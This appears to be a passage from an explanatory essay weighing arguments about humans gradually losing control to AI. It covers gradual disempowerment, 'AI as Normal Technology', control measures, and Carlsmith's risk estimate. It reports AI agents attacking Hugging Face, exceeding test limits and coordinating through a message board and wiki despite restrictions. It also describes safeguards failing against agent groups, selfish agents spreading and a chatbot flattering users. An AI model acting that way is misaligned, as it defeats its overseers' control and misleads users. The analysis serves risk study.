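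However, even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and staff its police, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd if the ruler goes too far. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, AI takes over this work too, so a government loses several reasons to listen to its citizens at about the same time. No existing state has been in that position, so the oil comparison is weaker evidence, but Norway's example also offers limited reassurance.

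Wages might not fall early enough to give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. The model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero in a fixed time, so it isn't evidence that this will happen. But it shows that several good years for workers would be compatible with the scenario.

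### How the economy, culture and the state make one another worse

Taxing AI profits and sharing them out is an obvious remedy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would leave people entirely dependent on the state's goodwill just as the state was losing its practical reasons to look after them. Companies that gain from automation could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits to it, as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes to smoking.

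Culture has always depended on people to hold its ideas. This gave some protection against harmful ideologies, since one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same character. Sydney is weak evidence that culture can survive without people, since it did little harm and became famous because people found it fascinating.

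Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways the process could end. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the path to absolute disempowerment, from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive.

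Extinction would require much more to go wrong than a loss of influence would. A tiny share of a vast economy could feed everybody, so people would starve only if the price of scarce resources rose faster than their incomes and no government stepped in. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why governments might not step in, but their case for lost influence is much stronger than their case for extinction.

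### Earlier versions, and whether they need disobedient machines

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow decline caused by systems getting better at pursuing whatever people can measure. A police force can use trial and error to reduce reported crime, but measuring how much crime it has prevented is much harder. For a while, reported and actual crime fall together. Eventually the system improves its figures by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. People correct the measures when they notice, until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct.

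This is Goodhart's law applied to whole institutions, and it does need misaligned systems. Christiano presents it as a result of failing to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend. A police chief whose AI really tried to help would hear about the hidden crimes. The second half of his essay, in which systems seek influence for themselves, belongs to the agent route.

Tobias Baumann questioned what was new in the essay, commenting that people and organisations already chase what is easy to measure and that AI might make this better or worse. Jan Kulveit, who later wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that human values might be a complex combination of easily measured goals, which good enough proxies could capture, and saw this as a reason for "careful optimism".

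Andrew Critch's "production web" (2021) gives competition a larger role. In the version he published with Stuart Russell in 2023, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies automate themselves to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those are faster too. An automated mine might sell to an automated steelworks, which makes machines for the mine. Once enough companies trade in such a loop, they have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". This could happen even if every system served its own company faithfully, because the danger comes from what the companies do together.

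In 2024 Critch estimated an additional 50 per cent chance of a related danger, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal judgement, and its dates are far more precise than the argument can support.

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition acts on AI systems much as evolution acts on animals. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI agents in use quietly put their own spread ahead of their users' interests, and firms copy these agents 10 per cent more often than the others in each round of replacement. After fifty rounds, they make up more than half of all agents. Nobody has to build a selfish system deliberately, but the argument concludes that selfish systems will spread, so it fails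 if every system keeps obeying its owner. The outcome also depends on what people select for. Farmers have bred cattle for docility for thousands of years, and buyers who could recognise a selfish agent would stop copying it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts sudden, "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Like gradual disempowerment, her hypothesis doesn't need disobedient systems. But some of her examples, such as propaganda and cyberattacks, involve people using AI to do harm, so it fits an argument about disasters without malice less well. Her scenario also ends in collapse, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the economy might keep growing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore list the two as separate risks and call gradual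 disempowerment "gradual aligned AI takeover", since it could happen even if each system behaved as people intended.

### Does a slow decline hide a seizure of power?

Carl Shulman, who helped develop the race model, objected in a comment that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking that nobody seizes control by force. If AI systems run everything, they also run every effective army. If people have lost control permanently, AI systems must be able to defeat any attempt to take it back. Shulman pointed to a Vox article that presented the essay as a description of people becoming irrelevant without a takeover.

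Christiano largely accepted this. He agreed that he had been unclear about where his story ended, and that a takeover by machines would follow soon after the slow decline, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome. He later wrote that misaligned power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. His first scenario is therefore more a path to takeover by AI agents than an alternative to it.

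Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that the loss could become permanent without any power grab by AI. Suppose a parliament decides that automation has gone too far and orders the systems to stop. If they refuse, Shulman is right and AI has seized power. If they obey, people were still in control. Disempowerment with obedient machines can therefore be permanent only if nobody with the authority to give this order ever gives it and sticks to it.

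That could happen, because a country that stopped alone might fall behind its rivals, and its leaders might be unable to tell what the order would break. But a small group might also keep the authority and use it only for themselves, in which case the rest of humanity would have lost control to other people. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this danger, but argue that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems instead. That would require the people at the top to be as constrained by competition as everyone else, which is plausible for a company in a crowded market but much less so for a government with no serious rivals.

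### Would obedient AI warn its owners?

An AI system that served its owner well would presumably tell them they were losing control. Shulman thought the middle of Christiano's story was unstable for this reason. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. Rohin Shah similarly expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning. A commenter called SoerenMind replied that a partly aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to fix alignment, unless people could check its answers.

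A warning would have saved the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who didn't know that he should stop. It does less for a firm that already knows what automation is doing to society but will go bankrupt if it keeps its workers while its rivals replace theirs. Warnings could still help if governments received them too and used them to agree on common limits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest building AI delegates to argue for people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining, but they doubt that advice alone can remove the incentives.

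### Would voters and owners keep legal control?

People would still legally have their votes and their shares in companies, but Kulveit and colleagues expect both to give them much less influence. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI systems would advise them on what to pass, draft the text and explain existing law. On ownership, they cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

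The aristocrats' example is a good reason to doubt that owning today's assets guarantees influence over tomorrow's economy, but they lost their influence to other people. If today's shareholders lost theirs in the same way, it would go to whoever owned the most productive AI. For AI systems to gain that influence themselves, they would need to control wealth in practice while people owned it on paper, or governments would have to let them own it outright. Governments can refuse to allow AI ownership, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend considering a ban on it.

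Delegation of the first kind is harder to forbid. A minister who never has time to read her AI adviser's drafts still has the legal power to reject them, but she doesn't use it. Whether she has lost control depends on whether she could start using that power again when something went wrong, which would require staff who still understood the subject.

### Would people notice in time and fight back?

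A process that takes decades gives people time to respond, and they would have more if firms were slow to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this time is little use if those who profit from the process oppose each attempt to respond. Rules that keep people in charge have a cost, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may lose ground to countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees that there is no good solution and thinks the problem would remain even if the world survived the more sudden dangers.

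Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that this picture leaves out society's capacity for conflict. He criticises Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios people drift towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in the past people have organised, resisted and changed how a technology developed. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can bring it down, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", long before any machine could take control.

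Jedlička is right that the decline would be unlikely to go smoothly. But his criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues in one respect, because much of their argument is about how AI might weaken the feedback that protects people, such as strikes, elections and the threat of revolt. The disagreement is about the timing of resistance. People have a lot of bargaining power if they rebel while firms still need workers and the army still needs soldiers, but very little if they wait until neither is true. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect early resistance, but it might not succeed, and a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police faster.

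### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

The best data so far are about individuals who rely on a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment.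 A sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars but has a satellite receiver can still go where he wants.

A transcript seldom reveals what somebody values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. An AI model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or the user might hand over decisions in many parts of life. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. The rate for severe action distortion below comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

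| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Claude rarely invented the false belief. More often, the user brought a suspicion and asked for confirmation, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer.

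Sharma and colleagues think the rate of actual harm is probably higher than measured, because people may never return to the chat to say that they regret something. But mistaken ratings could also have made the measured rates too high. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95 per cent of the time, but an error of one level could still turn a moderate case into a severe one. Severe cases are so rare that if the AI wrongly gave a severe rating to one ordinary conversation in a thousand, those errors alone would exceed the measured rate for beliefs. A search for users who treated Claude as their master also wrongly included users who had ordered Claude to call *them* master.

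Two further findings bear on whether people will correct the problem. In conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This weakens the hope that AI will warn its owners, because a company that trains its model on such ratings may teach it to say what people want to hear.

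### How far individual reliance is from losing collective control

Sharma and colleagues describe the loss that Kulveit's group fears as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they themselves measured. A man who lets Claude write his break-up message still earns a wage, pays tax and votes. The loss Kulveit's group fears can also occur without the kind Sharma's group measured. An accountant who loses her job to software may understand what is happening and act on her own values throughout, even though the government now needs her less.

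Sharma and colleagues suggest how important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. The drift could happen if those teams do better but produce work that no longer reflects their human members' values. Sharma and colleagues also mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches. A speech that misrepresents its speaker's views matters more for collective control than a private message that does the same, but they didn't examine how often such speeches occur.

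Evidence about collective control would have to come from institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. A lasting fall in workers' share of income would support the first step in the chain from work to political influence. To support the later steps, researchers would also have to find that governments became less responsive to citizens where that share had fallen most.

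## "AI as Normal Technology": the case that people will stay in control

People who fear gradual disempowerment assume that humans will hand most of their work and decisions to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to hand over much less, to do it slowly, and to keep supervising whatever they delegate.

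*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and argues that AI could eventually automate most mental work, as machines have automated most physical work. It also argues that AI will remain a tool, that its effects will take decades to spread, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. The essay presents this as the middle of the range of likely outcomes and gives no probability for it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true, which may explain its readership but doesn't rebut its argument.

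### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that worries about loss of control should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Bostrom's story begins with a machine far more intelligent than any person, but they think intelligence is the wrong thing to worry about, partly because no single scale ranks animals, people and machines. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge.

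Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power then lets them escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they would rather stop capable systems from gaining much power. A program might analyse a bank's accounts better than any of its staff, for example, without having permission to move money. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that power will follow capability, so they try instead to align powerful systems with human goals.

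"AI as Normal Technology" also compares AI with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. In chess this makes no difference, because a person is too slow to add anything to the machine's play. But few jobs depend on such speed. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people run the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second matters for control, because a system that could talk its operators into anything could get whatever power they meant to withhold. But an AI that beat every human debater would not refute this prediction unless its audience then acted against their own interests.

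### Why adoption is slow where mistakes are costly

Much of the essay depends on distinguishing methods, applications and adoption. A better way of training models is an advance in methods. A product that uses it, such as a program that warns doctors about infections, is an application. Adoption happens when doctors rely on the program at work. Methods can improve in months while adoption takes decades, and most charts of AI progress show improvements in methods.

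The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Errors like this give hospitals good reason to be slow to adopt such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods.

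An impressive system can still be too unreliable for such work. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task only 82 per cent of the time. To complete it 98 per cent of the time, it must get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time. Learning from mistakes in the real world would help, but those mistakes can do harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because each round of testing could be only slightly more ambitious than the last.

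Organisations are slow to adapt to new technology even when mistakes would do little harm. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners rearranged their buildings and workers around production lines.

Early figures on AI use fit this pattern. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how much people have delegated to AI. The US Census Bureau's survey has the same drawback because it asks firms whether they use AI, so a firm where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as one whose AI agents run the warehouse. The share of firms using AI could rise steeply while adoption remained slow in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Better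 measures would be the hours of use, the importance of the decisions delegated to AI, and how often a person checks them.

This makes the thesis hard to test quickly. In a 2025 guide to the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to adopt it just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same logic, an impressive new model isn't evidence against it. Narayanan still gave a timescale of decades in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

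The essay also contains an answer to Kulveit and colleagues. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that more and more of people's work will be telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they do it. A lorry driver already inspects the brakes, secures the load and deals with customers, and those parts of the job are much harder to automate than motorway driving. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, workers keep their wages and the government still needs them. Kulveit's group would reply that AI could learn to do the checking too.

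### Is catastrophic misalignment too speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, so more measurements resolved the question. By contrast, a 10 per cent estimate for nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more measurements wouldn't remove the doubt.

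Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the paperclip story mainly because organisations adopt technology gradually, trusting a system with large tasks only after it has behaved well in small ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and send it back for redesign long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also mention the boat that circled the lagoon for points, and expect agents built that way to be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

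This argument is strong against a machine that takes orders too literally, but much weaker against one that understands an order and disregards part of it. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face noted in their reasoning that they were going beyond what the test allowed. Such a system could pass every early trial in which it had nothing to gain by breaking the rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception of this kind as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to catch it lying, and put several defences between it and anything important. These measures help, but they are not part of ordinary product trials, and someone has to decide to fund them.

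The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to labelling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example partly supports this objection, since astronomers urgently studied a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research, but they disagree with their critics about what governments should do before the results are in.

### Control without solving alignment

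Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about control dwell on two extremes. One is to train the model to behave well and then trust it. They call this a brittle defence against misuse, because a model often lacks the context to judge a request. If someone asks it for a persuasive email, it can't tell whether the email is for advertising or fraud. The other extreme is to have a person approve every action. This removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the firm loses out to a less careful rival.

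Engineers already use methods between these extremes for other dangerous or unreliable systems. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills could be allowed to pay suppliers on an approved list but not to add new ones. This applies the security principle of "least privilege", which gives each user only the access the job requires. A circuit breaker could stop all payments if the day's total exceeds a set limit. A monitoring program could send unusual bills to a person, and the bank could hold each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it. None of these controls requires the company to know the agent's actual objective.

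Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect businesses to adopt measures to control AI mostly out of self-interest, because a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth using. They think regulation should reinforce this incentive.

The AI Futures Project disputes that control without alignment will be enough as systems improve. A limit on payments works against an agent that makes mistakes, or a fairly clever one that tries to get round it. It may not work against a system that is better at finding gaps than the people who set the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those people will have AI too, but this helps only if they can trust it.

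### How the market punished careless carmakers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make companies careless, but they regard this as an old problem with a known remedy. American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators all once competed by neglecting safety, because other people suffered the harm and customers couldn't easily tell which firms were safe. This ended when regulators used inspections, liability or labelling to make neglecting safety expensive for the firms themselves.

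Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously, published a lot about their safety, and has the best record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results. It lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake before the fatal crash of 2018, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, also aggressive, faces lawsuits and regulators, and the outcome is still open. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause these failures, although four companies are too few to prove it.

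The Uber case therefore supports both sides. Competitive pressure led the engineers to remove a safeguard, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, and the company was penalised for it, but only after somebody had died.

This was possible only because of some features of road transport. Crashes happen in public, investigators can establish whose car was involved and what went wrong, and regulators can take away a licence. Each crash also harms few people, so everyone can learn from it before the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media lacks some of these features. Nobody can easily trace a social harm to a particular feed, and companies came under pressure to copy TikTok's heavy use of recommendations while regulators were slow to act. They conclude that each industry needs its own rules and that regulators should start gathering evidence early.

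"AI as Normal Technology" treats races between countries as less worrying, because a country that uses AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. It compares AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. But the essay leaves out military AI, so it doesn't answer Bob Work's worry that one side's autonomous weapons would force the other side to build them.

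### Companies that test models on their own computers

Few of those features were present at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly the work of an internal research model. That model was never for sale, so customers couldn't punish the company by refusing to buy it. OpenAI had no operating licence to lose, and much of the cost fell on Hugging Face. OpenAI itself worked out whose agents were responsible.

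The most damaging reply to *AI as Normal Technology* is that slow adoption protects people only if the danger comes from adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they saw the risks as arising mainly from deployment. But a company can give a new model tools, credentials and a thousand copies of itself before any hospital has considered buying it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were thinking of people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an agent that starts attacking on its own.

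AI companies may also be the quickest adopters, because they understand the product and can change their working habits quickly. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He found it perhaps ironic that his own field was having to adapt first.

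The July attack also exposed a weakness in safeguards that watch one agent at a time. Suppose each agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past the safeguards. With 1,200 agents, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents can't communicate, there will rarely be more than two escapes, and staff can deal with them. If they share a message board, the first to escape can tell all the others how to do it.

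Closing one channel may not be enough to prevent this, since OpenAI's agents also used an old wiki website to contact each other despite restrictions. This is a reason to design and test safeguards for the whole group rather than give up on control. Groups of agents leave more traces than single ones, and monitoring did raise an alarm in June.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

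On 14 September 2026 they responded to the summer's incidents in an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others.

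The last of these admissions is that cyberattacks are now an urgent risk, because agents can carry them out without human help. This affects the paper's argument. "AI as Normal Technology" aimed to stop capability from turning into power by controlling what access people give to AI systems, but a system that can hack can get access that nobody gave it.

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold to the framework. They agree with security experts that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but deny that this makes controlling agents a solved problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in research on control, tools that apply existing research, and changes within companies to ensure that staff use those tools. They still think that an extra dollar spent on control is likely to achieve more than one spent on alignment.

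Liability would partly solve the problem with internal testing, because OpenAI would have to pay for Hugging Face's losses. It would help less with a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

They also claim that the incidents support continuity, their central idea that dangerous behaviour will become obvious while it is still fairly harmless. They argue that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were "incompetent at hiding their traces". The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because the agents hardly tried to hide from people, so the incident is little evidence of how well they could have done it. If agents start to hide from people only once they are good at it, the early warnings could stop when people need them most.

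The economics blogger Noah Smith concluded from the attack that replacing workers with AI will be a lot harder than most people think. He argued in Noahpinion's *Roundup #87* that AI can make workers obsolete only if it can act for long periods without supervision. This helps the case for slow adoption, because managers who have read about the July agents may well want a person to supervise their own.

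### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main policy. Resilience is the ability to keep working after a shock, and it includes steps taken beforehand to limit the damage. Some of these steps would be useful however AI develops. They include protecting whistleblowers, requiring incident reports, helping software developers find their own security flaws, and hiring more technical experts in government.

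"AI as Normal Technology" opposes what it calls nonproliferation, or restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. It argues that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. It also argues that if everyone depended on a few approved models, a flaw in one could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies, which is in its view a greater danger than a rogue machine.

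"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that making powerful models widely available involves a gamble. Wide availability helps people defend themselves if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

Resilience suits harms like the Flash Crash, which left a market that could be repaired. It can't reverse a permanent loss of control, so a policy of resilience relies heavily on the assumption that small failures will come before large ones. The measures that would help in any future don't require this assumption, and governments could adopt them without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

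In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advised against building "AI organizations", meaning large, complex groups of agents that a developer controls and runs alongside human institutions instead of within them. They thought this would give AI the kind of power that safety measures are meant to deny it. The warning now looks prescient, because OpenAI had trained its research model to work with other agents, and the agents used that ability to organise an attack.

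### Common ground with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, wrote a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The statement grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised not to find any.

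In the statement, "strong AGI" means systems that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world will not be normal at all if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

Narayanan, Kapoor and three others thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. Rapid progress on benchmarks therefore doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They doubt that such tests measure the ability to do a job, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three put the midpoint of their forecasts for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035.

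The two camps agree more about safety than their reputations suggest. Both say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of anything critical, such as a data centre, a nuclear weapon or a technology company. Both also want independent audits and say that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

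Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* group about what happens when AI systems become better than people at almost everything. The group expects people to lose control at that point, so it considers alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long experience of the real world, which would slow its development. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Narayanan repeated the condition in his July lecture, defending the framework "unless and until" there is some such break with the past.

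The two sides can watch how fast AI progresses as companies automate more of their research. Narayanan and Kapoor's position gets stronger if progress stays steady because the need for experiments, data and customers keeps it from speeding up. If progress speeds up sharply with little help from the outside world, they lose one of their main reasons for expecting people to have time.

### Fukuyama and the temptation to delegate

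A person can start taking the danger more seriously without accepting the whole story about superintelligence. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Delegation and Destruction*, wrote that learning more about the likely future of AI had made him better appreciate its "real dangers". As his title indicates, he links the danger to delegation. This premise is about people and institutions, and one can accept it without believing that machines will develop a will to power.

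This premise is also the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case most open to objection. They call letting AI do larger tasks from start to finish an "ever-present temptation", and expect the resulting errors to stop people from giving up too much control. The carmakers' errors were public, and the company responsible bore the consequences. A firm has much less reason to hold back if its errors stay hidden for years, or if somebody else bears the consequences.

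## Carlsmith's probability estimate: is the risk too speculative to act on?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had already tried to estimate its probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together, which produced about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

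### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three abilities. They outperform the best people at some kind of work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to include what they could gain from having power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
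|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
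| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure in the middle column assumes that the premises above it are true. The 40 per cent for permanent disempowerment, for example, applies only if AI systems have already done about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. The total covers only the agent route, because Carlsmith leaves out disasters that don't centre on AI systems seeking power.

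Carlsmith gives 40 per cent to the claim that safe systems will be difficult to build, because he sees reasons on both sides. Developers select systems by how they behave, without directly controlling their objectives, and a system might pretend to be safer than it is. But training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he expects ordinary tests to expose many faults before release. He gives serious damage 65 per cent because there will be many developers, some of them careless, and the others will feel pressure to keep up. But he also expects smaller accidents to come first, and companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

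The final premise is partly a claim about values. Someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future might not regard the loss of human power as a catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that people might one day rightly choose to share power with AI, but he worries that they will lose power without choosing to.

Small changes to the inputs make a large difference to the total. Carlsmith gives 40 per cent to each of two premises, that safe systems will be hard to build and that the damage will grow into permanent disempowerment. Raising both to 80 per cent makes the total 21 per cent, and lowering both to 20 per cent makes it 1.3 per cent. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He admits that his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The total could also rise with time, because if the first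 two premises turn out to be true, his other four numbers multiply to 9.9 per cent without any change in his views on safety.

### Possible is not probable

Sceptics object that a disaster can be very improbable even if each step towards it is possible, because every step has to happen. For example, Broad and Metz (2026) report in *AI could possibly end humanity* that a single gallon of anthrax could end human life if somebody distributed it suitably. Nobody has done so, and most of the difficulty lies in the distribution.

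An essay in Breakthrough Journal, written after the attack on Hugging Face, applies similar reasoning to AI. Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones. They want anyone who predicts catastrophe to explain how it would happen, and they distrust precise-looking numbers that rest on unexamined assumptions.

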